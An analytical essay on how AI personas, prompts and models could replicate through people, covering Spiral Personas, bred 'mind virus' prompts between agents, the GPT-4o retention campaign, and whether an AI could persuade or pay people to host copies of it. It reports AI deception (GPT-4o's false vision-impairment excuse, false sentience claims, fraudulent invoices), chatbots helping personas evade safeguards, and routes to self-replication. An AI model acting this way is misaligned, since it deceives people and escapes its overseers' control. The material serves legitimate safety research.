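Dawkins came close to a full memetic explanation in a note about the song "Auld Lang Syne". Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but nearly everyone sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins suggested that the "s" and "k" of "sake" stand out when a roomful of people is singing, so a child who doesn't know the words will pick up the wrong version even if only one singer in 20 uses it. He proposed testing this by having a few people sing "God saves our gracious Queen" to see whether the extra "s" would catch on.

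Cultural attraction is another possible explanation. "For the sake of" is an ordinary English phrase, and people who don't understand "For auld lang syne" may add the missing words themselves. An experimenter could teach the song to two groups who had never heard it, and include someone who sings the wrong words in only one group. If "the sake of" were equally common in both groups, people would be reinventing the phrase, and its loud consonants would explain very little of its spread.

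## Chatbot personas that users pass on

In 2025 some ChatGPT users began sharing texts meant for chatbots as well as people. When someone pasted one into a new conversation, the chatbot might start playing a character that claimed to be conscious, and its replies gave the user more text to post. These users could have the chatbot write the next version, whereas the reader of a chain letter can only copy it or change it by hand.

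From about April 2025, users reported that their chatbot had "awakened" or that an entity had emerged in their conversations. Adele Lopez described these cases in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a forum post from that September. The personas wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness, so Lopez called them Spiral Personas. Nearly all the cases seemed to start with ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o, its default model at the time.

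### From a chat to a post and back

The order and timing varied, but a typical case went through these steps:

| Step | What the user does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| The persona appears | Has long conversations, or pastes in a seed | Generates replies in the voice of an awakened being |
| The first post | Writes a short introduction and posts it on Reddit | Generates the long manifesto that follows |
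| Seeds | Tests short prompts and posts those that work | Drafts prompts that describe or evoke such a persona |
| Saving the persona | Stores a description and pastes it into later chats | Drafts the description and plays the character again |
| Moving to another model | Opens the other service and pastes the description there | Often suggests the move; the new model takes up the character |
| The next user | Finds a seed and tries it | Generates a similar persona, if the seed works |

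Users called the saved descriptions "spores". A spore is meant to bring back a particular persona, rather than just one of the same general kind, as a seed does. Most users kept their spores to themselves, but a few spread them widely, and people shared guides for non-technical users on how to make them.

Lopez found that many of these users gradually stopped posting about anything else. By June and July 2025, some were posting text that the model had written almost entirely. When moderators of ordinary forums removed these posts, users set up their own forums, where they also shared seeds and spores.

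The model only generated text, while OpenAI's computers ran it and users started the conversations and copied the text between websites. Even when two personas appeared to talk to each other, a person had to copy each message from one to the other. Lopez thinks the personas' elaborate greetings and sign-offs developed partly because users needed to see which part to copy.

Some of these exchanges switched to base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits. People who forwarded these messages without decoding them knew they were passing something on, as a luck letter's reader does, but knew as little about its contents as someone who opened ILOVEYOU.

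For seeds, R is the number of people who see each one, multiplied by the share who try it, the share of those who get a persona, and the share of those who then post a seed of their own. Suppose that 200 people see a seed and 2 per cent paste it into a chatbot. If half of them get the persona, and half of that group post a seed, R is 200 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. There is evidence only for the share who get a persona, from Lopez, who tried a few seeds on GPT-5 and found that they worked about half the time.

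### Did the personas spread or just appear?

Lopez looked by hand through hundreds, possibly thousands, of public accounts, mostly on Reddit. She didn't use AI, in case it distorted the results. Searching this way is reasonable for discovering a pattern, but it can't show how common the pattern is, because she looked for accounts that fitted it and didn't sample from a defined population. She also found only a few transcripts of the conversations in which personas first appeared.

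Lopez had no comparison group either. She names heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors of who was affected. Checking whether these predict anything would require knowing how common they are among similar ChatGPT users who never encountered such a persona.

It is also unclear how many personas came from seeds. Lopez believes that GPT-4o produced them without being asked, while other models usually needed prompting. If so, their number could have grown even if nobody had passed anything on, much as crystal seeds can form by themselves in Adams and Lipson's example.

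The timing suggests that the model itself was the main cause at first. Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025, a small number over the next few months, and a sudden rise at the start of April. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o on 27 March. Users also credited ChatGPT's memory of past chats, but OpenAI added that on 10 April, after the rise had begun. An update reaches all of a model's users at once, so it fits a sudden rise better than spread from person to person, which usually takes time to build up. The phenomenon declined noticeably in August, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

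Some users were also upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts, and thought that somebody had stolen them. Lopez takes this as evidence that the main themes arose independently in most cases. She reads that independence as a clue to what the models want, but it also weakens the case for replication, because two people can get the same ideas from the same model without either copying the other.

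A commenter on a later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, suggests that a model might produce such text unprompted because vague spiritual language is common in training data. Some users also respond to this language with enormous enthusiasm, so training that rewards user engagement could favour it. This is speculation, but it would explain the similarities without any seeds.

Accidental details that get passed on, like the "51 days" in the luck letters, would be better evidence of copying. A researcher could look for odd phrases or errors that appear in one seed and then in the posts of people who used it, but not in what the same model generates for other people.

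Fairly direct testimony exists for only one route, in which a single user transfers a persona between models. A commenter on Lopez's post describes having a chatbot condense its character into a short "personality sigil". The commenter reports that this text brought back the same persona on GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, but that models which reason at length before answering tended to drop it. The commenter did not have anyone else check how alike the personas were, and was recovering from a months-long altered mental state that had begun during these experiments.

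### The persona as a symptom

If something was replicating, it may not have been the persona. *Persona Parasitology* argues that the replicator is a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom of it, as a cough is a symptom that helps a cold virus spread. On this view, the persona's apparent intentions are weak evidence of whether the pattern is harmful. A persona could express a sincere wish for friendship and still belong to a pattern that spreads by taking over its users' lives.

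Another commenter on Lopez's post compares a seed to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold in the same way. The prion supplies very little information, because the other proteins could already take that shape. Likewise, a seed may only trigger a character that the model has already learned to play. Sperber makes a similar point about contagious laughter. *Persona Parasitology* says in a footnote that prions may be the better analogy.

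Some personas used "glyphs", strings of emojis and alchemical symbols, as compact messages. In a small test of how much meaning glyphs could carry, Lopez gave one such message to several models and told them only that it was meant for an AI. Most of their translations shared a gist, about minds that shouldn't be confined and the need for community, but differed greatly in detail. One model replied that there was nothing to translate. So the symbols conveyed a mood fairly well but specific content badly.

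*Persona Parasitology* borrows a trade-off from the study of parasites. A parasite can gain by taking more from its host, but if it disables the host too early, it loses the chance to spread. How much harm it can afford depends on its route:

| Route | What has to happen | Expected harm to the user |
|---|---|---|
| A continuing private relationship | The user keeps coming back for weeks or months | Low, because the user has to stay well enough to continue |
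| Posting to other people | The user has to function long enough to post | Higher, although a visibly unwell person may put readers off |
| Training data | The user only has to upload the text once | Possibly very high |
| Messages between AI systems | No user has to do anything | Unclear, because nothing selects against harming people |

The first row doesn't fit the comparison with infection very well, because a private relationship keeps the pattern going in one user's chats but doesn't spread it to anyone new. The essay acknowledges an exception to the second row, since a user's dramatic breakdown can attract attention and help the pattern spread.

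The essay makes four predictions from this analysis:

1. Distinct strains should appear within about a year, each suited to a particular route or kind of user. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would count against strong selection. So would personas that freely combined several routes.
2. Features that help transmission, such as asking for continuity or campaigning for AI rights, should become standard. Decorative ones, such as spirals, should change more easily.
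3. If AI companies suppress these personas, harder-to-detect versions should appear within months.
4. Cases should divide into the nearly harmless and the very harmful, with fewer in between. The essay is least sure of this one.

It also gives reasons the predictions might fail. People and models can mix these texts freely, so strains may not stay separate. Companies replace the models every few months, which could wipe out whole lineages. If few people are involved, there may not have been enough generations for strains to diverge.

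### What the users believed

The comparison with parasites leaves out why people posted the texts. One commenter on Lopez's post argues that they had a good reason if the personas had convinced them that a conscious being was in danger of deletion and that posting strange messages might help. The commenter calls this misguided altruism and points out that a parasite's host doesn't usually volunteer to help it.

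The commenter compares Lopez's account to a description of Christianity as an infectious text that makes its hosts gather in large buildings and read it aloud. Such a description might be accurate, but it would omit that Christians spread the text because they believe it is true.

Another commenter prefers the account that leaves out the beliefs. On this view, the texts that spread will be those that claim sentience and rights, whether or not any AI is sentient. The first commenter replies that this prediction already depends on psychology, because it assumes that people tend to believe such claims and act on them. If we treat users as black boxes, we can't say in advance which texts they will pass on.

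Lopez answers that a user's good motives don't settle whether the relationship is parasitic. She imagines an ant that enjoys its fungal infection and wants to share the feeling. She also thinks many users acted partly from an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had encouraged. A third commenter objects that these users more likely had that sense already and the chatbots reinforced it.

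Lopez may be right that consent doesn't rule out harm, but harm isn't evidence of replication. The critic's question about which features of the text persuaded people remains open, and was also central to the earlier dispute about memes. An experiment could give one group seeds that claim the persona is conscious and a similar group seeds that don't, then count how many people in each group post the results.

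Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) argue in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, though without data, that news and everyday talk about AI have loosened people's assumptions about what counts as a mind. This makes it easier for someone who then has a remarkable conversation with a chatbot to accept the chatbot as a person, and online communities can spread and strengthen that conclusion. On this account, people mainly pass on a readiness to believe that a chatbot is a person.

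### Inside the conversations

Lopez had few transcripts, but *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on the complete or partial chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some responded to a survey, and others came through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers attributed 81 per cent of the chats to GPT-4o, although they couldn't identify the model for nine participants.

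The researchers drew up 28 categories, such as a chatbot implying that it has feelings, and had another AI model label every message. In a sample of 560 messages that people also labelled, the model's labels matched those of the majority about 78 per cent of the time. The model labelled 21.2 per cent of the chatbots' messages as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient.

In the logs, one participant asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The chatbot supplied one, and the participant pasted it into many conversations and kept revising it. Other participants devised rituals and coded messages to carry over the memory of "their" chatbot and to check that it was still the same one.

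The logs also show that users and chatbots influenced each other. In the three messages after a user treated the chatbot as a person, the chatbot was about 2.3 times as likely as usual to imply that it was sentient. After a message that expressed romantic interest, from either side, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average. People who were already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to express romantic interest, so the second result doesn't show that romance kept them talking.

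The study is much weaker evidence on whether people pass personas on to each other, because its categories cover psychological harm, not the sharing of prompts. All the participants had reported harm, so we can't use the sample to estimate how often people use such personas without trouble, or to test the prediction that private relationships do less damage than public posting.

### Sydney returns through training data

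A persona can also reach a new model through its training data, without anyone pasting in a description. In early 2023 the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, code-named Sydney internally, became famous for seemingly sincere and unsettling remarks about its relationship with people. Microsoft changed the system within weeks, and users could no longer call up the character. By then, transcripts and commentary had spread through social media, blogs and newspapers, and AI companies had begun to train new models on text that included them.

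Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, asked 12 models for fairy tales with a hidden meaning, on six topics such as the coexistence of humans and AI, and with 21 pairs of animals. The models wrote under three sets of instructions. One was empty, one contained Bing's long original prompt, and one was the words "You are Sydney". That gave 12 × 3 × 6 × 21 = 4,536 texts.

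The three-word prompt works only because the models learned about Sydney in training and store a description of the persona in their weights. The prompt does little more than name Sydney, so it would not work on a model whose training data never mentioned the name.

The original Sydney often repeated nearly identical phrases, probably because Microsoft had configured the text generation badly. Milička and Bednářová found the same habit in stories by large recent models that don't have that problem. In one story by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a turtle and a hedgehog each confess their weaknesses in a string of short, matching sentences. The recent models may have learned the habit from Sydney's transcripts.

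That is an example, not a measurement. The researchers made the collection for others to analyse and leave open whether the two Sydneys resemble each other more than either resembles the default persona. No one can run the original again for comparison, because the model versions behind it are no longer available. The new Sydney may also come as much from what journalists wrote about the character as from the original Sydney's own words.

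Most of the people who helped Sydney return probably posted transcripts because they found them funny or alarming, not because they wanted to preserve Sydney. By contrast, Lopez found that many of the 2025 manifestos were explicitly meant to get their ideas into the training data of later models. The Sydney case suggests this could work, but each generation takes as long as a company needs to train and release a new model.

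### Prompts bred to spread between agents

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an idea can spread when AI agents are the only readers. The experiments don't directly show how people respond to a seed, but they measure steps that nobody has measured for Lopez's personas.

In the first set-up, six agents worked on a shared programming project for 30 turns each. The researchers gave one of them different standing instructions, which contained an ideology and an urge to spread it, and let it only send messages to the others. To find effective instructions, they had an AI model rewrite a pool of candidates, scored the results by how well they spread, and repeated this with the best. An agent counted as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology at the end.

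The results depended on the ideology and the model. Concern for whales spread more easily than belief in AI supremacy over humans. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model were susceptible to that belief, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune to it. When the first agent could reach only one other agent, which would have to persuade the rest, the ideas usually spread no further.

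The second set-up tested longer chains. An infected agent met one new agent at a time, and the system erased each agent's conversation afterwards, so an idea lasted only if the agent had written it to a file. Some of these prompts were instructions to carry out an action, such as creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency, and to pass the instructions on.

When an agent saved those instructions in the file that the system loaded at every start, it infected the next agent in 55 per cent of meetings. The rate fell to 17 per cent when they were in another file, mostly because the agent never brought the matter up. For R to exceed 1, an agent would need to meet two others at the higher rate and six at the lower. A saved persona may well similarly spread more often if the chatbot loads it automatically than if the user has to remember to paste it in.

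Ideologies often changed as agents restated them in their own words. A message about American dominance turned into a note about the agents' reliance on Linux and a common type of processor. Only a ritual of recognising other minds survived from a call for AI rights. The messages spread just as well even after they no longer carried the original idea. Repeated selection favoured prompts with instructions to copy them word for word, and these changed much less.

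Adding a short paragraph about "mind viruses" to an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to breed prompts that would overcome the warning. The warned agent often persuaded the infected one to delete the instructions that had infected it. Prompts bred in the same way also failed on a mock social network, where other posts diluted them and agents trusted strangers less. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, the researchers found several attempts to start something similar, but none was very successful.

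These experiments bear on two of the predictions in *Persona Parasitology*. The prompts often mentioned consciousness, resonance and persistence, much like the texts that Lopez collected, but the AI model tended to use such language even without selection. When Papadopoulos and colleagues had the same model write new, unselected prompts, 96 per cent mentioned consciousness or persistence, compared with 99 per cent of the successful evolved ones. Resonance appeared in 29 per cent of the new prompts and 22 per cent of the evolved ones. Most other models they tried had the same tendency.

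If language about spirals and resonance is still common in late 2026, that may be because models readily produce it rather than because it helps anything spread. Removing this language did make the prompts somewhat less effective on average, especially the harmful ones, but some spread well without it.

The laboratory search failed to breed prompts that got past the warning, which is weak evidence against the prediction that countermeasures will soon produce evasive versions. But the search was short, and people who want to preserve a persona have more time and more ideas. Testing the prediction about separate strains requires a count of public posts from 2025 and 2026, sorted by route and by type of persona, which neither the experiments nor the chat logs contain.

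### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some users tried to preserve a whole model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Users protested in large numbers, and within five days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026).

The success was temporary. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Campaigners answered that free users couldn't choose it at all and that ChatGPT kept switching others to newer models. OpenAI went ahead. Four days later it also withdrew the API version closest to the one in ChatGPT, which other companies' programs had been able to use (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

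The campaign has continued, with more modest demands. In October, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) counted 23,930 signatures on a petition to keep the model available, in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). A second petition, from February, asked OpenAI to release the weights for non-commercial research and had 472 signatures. More than 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 28 February. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded to these later demands. Some older versions remained in the API, but GPT-4o is due to leave it on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

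Lopez writes that GPT-4o "inspired" the first campaign to defend it and that future models will know the tactic works. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. That could happen without the model planning it, because people defend things they are fond of.

But many campaigners had other reasons. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied nearly 1,500 posts from August 2025. Some users had spent months adapting their work to GPT-4o and found its successor worse at that work. Others objected on principle to a company taking away a choice they had paid for. The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their 'romantic' companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o* reports that over 33 per cent of the posts described the chatbot as more than a tool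 and 22 per cent as a companion. Wu found a similar mixture in 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. People also petition to save things that can't talk to them, such as cancelled television series.

Most of the users' demands would have kept GPT-4o running without producing copies outside OpenAI. Publishing the weights, however, would let other people make copies. A promise not to delete the weights would preserve a file that might never run again. QbitAI contrasts OpenAI's silence with Anthropic's November 2025 promise to keep the weights of every model it had released for as long as the company exists.

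The campaign may have had some effect on later models. According to Clubic, OpenAI says it took users' feedback into account in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and users can now choose a friendly style and adjust the chatbot's warmth. If OpenAI added these settings because people missed GPT-4o, users helped pass part of its manner on to its successors, even though they couldn't save the model itself.

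## How an AI might persuade or pay people to run copies of it

Some campaigners asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights. Publishing them would not by itself have produced another running copy, because a downloaded model does nothing until someone loads it onto a computer, just as ILOVEYOU did nothing until someone opened it. Unlike the worm, a model also needs someone to keep paying for the computer.

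The evidence on whether a model could persuade or pay people to run copies of it is indirect. Researchers have studied how well AI persuades people and how AI agents hire them, but mostly for other purposes.

### What people would have to do

A running copy of a model depends on four jobs, and who can do them depends on whether the developer has published the weights:

| Job | Open-weight model | Closed model |
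|---|---|---|
| Supply the weights | Anyone can download the published file | Only the developer can, unless the file leaks or somebody steals it |
| Supply a machine | Anyone with a powerful enough computer, or a company that rents computers out | The developer or its cloud provider |
| Pay for it | Whoever runs the copy, or a backer | The developer |
| Keep it running | Whoever looks after the machine | The developer's staff |

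One enthusiast can do all four jobs for a small open-weight model, which may run on a laptop. The largest open-weight models need equipment that most people would have to rent. The rental company may not know what its customer is running, so it can help run a copy without having agreed to.

Persuading a member of the public isn't enough to keep a copy of a closed model running. A customer can set up another agent on the developer's service, but can lose it if the developer closes the account.

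An AI agent with money still needs a willing host. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) counts an agent as self-funding once its expected revenue covers what it spends on the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Such an agent may still depend on one particular machine or account, and whoever controls that machine or account can shut the agent down however much money it has.

### How well AI persuades people

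*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

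| Persuaders | Shift towards the position, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

The human debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations.

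The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were poor at noticing false ones.

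In the fourth experiment, participants talked for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Part of the AI's lead came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

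This shows that an AI can get strangers to give away money, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would host a model for months. The participants had just received the £1, the cause was a well-known children's charity, and they decided only once. A host would have to spend their own money or give up the use of their own machine, and would face the same decision every month. A host would also have time to find out that the AI had exaggerated, whereas the conversation in the donation experiment ended before anyone could check much.

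About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants from the donation experiment another £1 and asked again. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect. The AI's effect on political attitudes lasted somewhat longer, but it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again, mostly about ten months later.

These follow-ups measured how much of a short conversation's effect remained when the conversation wasn't repeated. A model running on a person's own computer could talk to them every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, whereas someone who had used a chatbot for a year might treat its request more like one from a friend. So the experiment gives little reason to expect long-term hosting, but it can't rule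 it out.

Pressure can also fail. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an agent had pressed a software maintainer to accept its code but that the maintainer had refused.

### An early hiring test

An AI might pay people instead of persuading them. The best-known example of an AI hiring someone comes from tests of GPT-4 published in 2023. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. When the worker half-jokingly asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

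When GPT-4 tried to hire a human through TaskRabbit, its testers did much of the work. According to ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, they told GPT-4 that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and instructed it to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name, an email address and a debit card with $250. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher carried out its commands on the website and described the results to it in text.

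The worker opened the account, but GPT-4 faced another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It planned to give the puzzle to another instance of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. The researcher replaced that plan with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then sent the worker two puzzles in turn. The second puzzle had expired by the time GPT-4 submitted the answer, and the researcher ended the test.

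GPT-4 itself wrote the job offer, picked the worker and made up the excuse about its eyesight. The test showed that a model could deal with a hired person in writing, but not that it could decide to hire one, find the money or finish the job. ARC Evals had allowed help with seemingly trivial obstacles to explore what slightly better models might do. For its later report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), the group stopped helping agents that got stuck and stepped in only when a model refused a task.

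### Marketplaces where agents can hire people

By 2026 an AI agent could hire people online without a researcher clicking for it. RentAHuman, a website that opened that February, lets agents post jobs and pay people directly through software. According to its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, the site had more than 787,000 profiles in December, though the people listed may not be available for work.

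It is hard to tell how many of the employers are AIs, because how a listing was submitted doesn't show who decided to post it. A person can write a program that posts jobs, and an agent can use the web page. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 listings from the site's first weeks and found that 99 had come through software connections instead of the ordinary web page. One account had posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation. The median pay across all the listings was $25 per worker.

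*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) reports the site's own labels for the employers in a later set of 779 listings, collected on 31 May: 676 human, 72 agents or bots, and 31 "other". Nobody had verified these labels. In the February listings, almost every employer was labelled "human", even for jobs posted through software, so some employers with that label may well be agents. Two rival sites had one listing between them.

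The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, says that people who run or use agents post most of the jobs (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *Hire a human*). For one job, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try out the site paid somebody $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job".

Workers may find less work than the publicity suggests. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes two days that a WIRED reporter spent looking for work on RentAHuman. An agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. Every job he found was advertising for AI start-ups.

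Agents have also hired people for longer jobs. Andon Labs, which lets AI agents run small businesses as an experiment, opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. The owners had given it $100,000 and a three-year lease. According to Fortune (2026), Luna's two full-time workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, so their wages don't depend on Luna.

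These cases show that people will take instructions from an AI for money, even for months at a time if a company backs the job. None of them involved running a copy of the AI that hired them. The closest is probably a RentAHuman listing for a $90 design of a robot's outer shell, which included the words "I need a body", though a shell isn't a copy of the model. Mehta and Deshkumar think an agent may have written the listing without a person's help, but they can't be sure.

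### A budget for paid copying

If copies have to pay for new copies out of what they earn, the reproduction number is

R = lifetime in months × (monthly earnings − monthly cost) ÷ cost of setting up a new copy

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a copy lasts four months, earns 1,000 a month and costs 800 a month to run, and that setting up a new copy costs 400. Each copy saves 200 a month, or 800 over its lifetime, which pays for two new copies, so R is 2.

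If each copy also has to pay somebody 150 a month to look after the machine, it saves only 50 a month, or 200 over its lifetime. R falls to 0.5, so the number of copies shrinks instead of growing. The wages take 15 per cent of what the copy earns but three-quarters of what it could otherwise save. R stays above 1 only if the wages are below 100 a month.

| Change to the original figures | R |
|---|---|
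| None | 2 |
| Wages of 150 a month | 0.5 |
| Earnings fall by 10 per cent | 1 |
| Running costs rise by 10 per cent | 1.2 |
| The copy lasts two months instead of four | 1 |

Earnings could easily fall as copies multiply, because copies of the same model would offer the same services to the same customers. The formula also leaves out bad luck. A copy that saves 200 a month needs two months to afford its first successor, so it may never produce one if its host shuts it down sooner.

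A volunteer who looked after the machine for free would bring R back to 2, so persuasion can partly replace payment. If volunteers did all the work and covered all the costs, the copy's earnings would no longer matter. R would then depend, as it does for a chain letter, on how many people each copy asked and what share of them agreed. A copy that asked 50 people a month for four months would need more than one in 200 to agree for R to exceed 1. Email worms also needed only a small share of people to respond, but hosting a model is a much bigger favour than double-clicking an attachment, and nobody has measured how many people would do it.

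A copy could also ask many people for small donations. In the example, one copy costs 3,600 to set up and run for four months. If that were in pounds, and each conversation raised 21 pence as in the Save the Children experiment, paying for one copy would take about 17,000 conversations. People might give more if they weren't limited to a £1 bonus, or less if the money went to an AI's server bill. The participants were also paid about £12 an hour, so ten minutes of their time cost £2, twice the most any of them could donate.

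### What agents have earned

Agents that have to find their own income have documented earnings far below $1,000 a month. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models were each told to make as much money as possible in 72 hours, with $300 and a computer. None earned any revenue. One sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it hadn't done, and the researchers cancelled the invoices.

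According to etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026), using the models cost $2,833.35, or about $135 a day for each one. At that rate a month would cost about $4,000, five times the figure in the invented budget, though a cheaper model or a more economical agent would lower it. Three days is also very little time to start a business, and most of the agents were idle for more than half of it.

Taking over an existing business didn't help much either. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model spent 24 hours running a phone app that had 61 users. The app gained five users and no new revenue.

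Some agents have earned small amounts of money. *OpenLife* (2026) describes one that collected its essays into a short book and, on the 85th day of the experiment, sold a copy to a stranger for $5. In November 2026 a developer claimed that another agent had won about $5 in online contests within 30 hours, after he told it that its owner had died. The claim, reported in OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다*, rests on his own account.

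Luna's shop may have done better, though the reports conflict. In *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, Pena (2026) reports that one of the founders said in April that the shop was making a profit. But less than two weeks after the opening, KTVU reported that the founders thought a profit within three months was unlikely. The shop also began with $100,000 of other people's money, so any surplus would go towards their return before it could pay for copies.

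Other projects aim to build software that pays for its own copies. In February 2026 the maker of Automaton announced an AI that earns its own living and replicates without a human. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* explains the plan, in which a profitable agent funds a new one, but reports no profits or copies. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes server software designed to buy hosting for its own copies. Its developers tested it on a replica of a hosting market, so the test couldn't show whether real customers would pay enough to keep it going.

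### Useful, asked or paid

A person might run a copy of a model because it is useful to them, because the model asked them to, or because it paid them. The evidence for these reasons is very uneven:

| Reason | What people have been seen to do | What seems to be undocumented |
|---|---|---|
| The model is useful | Download open-weight models and run them, which is routine | Nothing essential |
| The model asked | Save personas and move them to other models, often at the chatbot's suggestion | Setting up and hosting a model's weights because the model asked |
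| The model paid | Other jobs for agents, with money that people or companies had supplied | Hosting a copy for wages that the model had earned |

Usefulness probably accounts for nearly all the copies that people run outside AI companies. People choose models that work well for them, so an open-weight model's traits affect how often it is copied, which makes it an active replicator in Dawkins's sense. A model can be copied for its usefulness without generating any text about copying or its own survival, just as growers replant banana shoots because they want the fruit.

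The GPT-4o campaign comes closest to the second case, although many campaigners had reasons of their own. Similarly, someone might keep a companion chatbot running on a home computer partly because they enjoy talking to it and partly because it asks them not to switch it off. To separate these motives, researchers could give similar groups of people two versions of one model that differ only in whether the chatbot makes that request, then count how many copies of each are still running after several months.

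The effect of payment is easier to isolate, because payments can stop. If the host then switches the machine off, the money was keeping the copy running. But a host who has come to rely on the model may pay the bill themselves, and that copy no longer needs to earn money.

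## How well spread can be stopped at the human step

People can refuse to open a worm, forward a letter or host a model, but an email worm can keep spreading even when 24 out of 25 recipients leave it alone. Defenders don't have to rely on refusals alone, because they can also change what happens before or after the person acts.

| Measure | What it changes | What people still have to get right |
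|---|---|---|
| Blocking attachments | Whether a recipient can open the file | Nothing, for the file types it covers |
| Confining attachments | What the program can do once it runs | Very little, unless they can approve exceptions |
| Phishing training | How often people click | Every message |
| Forwarding limits | How many chats a message reaches at once | Nothing, but they can forward it again |
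| Insecticide-treated bed nets | How often mosquitoes bite and how long they live | Sleeping under the net |
| Identity checks on buyers of computing power | Who can rent a machine | The seller has to spot a false customer |

### Blocking attachments in Outlook

After Melissa and ExploreZip in 1999, Microsoft first tried a patch that made Outlook display a warning before opening certain attachments. KC Lemson, who tested attachments for Outlook, writes in Microsoft's *The history of attachment security in Outlook, part 1* that when ILOVEYOU reached the company, she kept every copy she received and checked which version of Outlook had sent it. Many came from patched versions, so their users had presumably seen the warning and opened the attachment anyway.

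Eleven days after the outbreak, Microsoft (2000) announced a much stricter update. Outlook would no longer let users open types of attachment that could contain a program. Indiana University's *What is the Microsoft Outlook E-mail Security Update?* explains that users could see that a message had such an attachment but couldn't save or print it. Outlook would also ask for permission whenever another program tried to read the address book or send mail. The user had to wait five seconds before approving each email, so a worm emailing 500 addresses would have needed the user to click 500 times over about 42 minutes.

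Customers complained that the update kept them from accessing their own files, and some outside experts called it the "HELL patch". After a test version drew a backlash, Microsoft let administrators adjust the restrictions.

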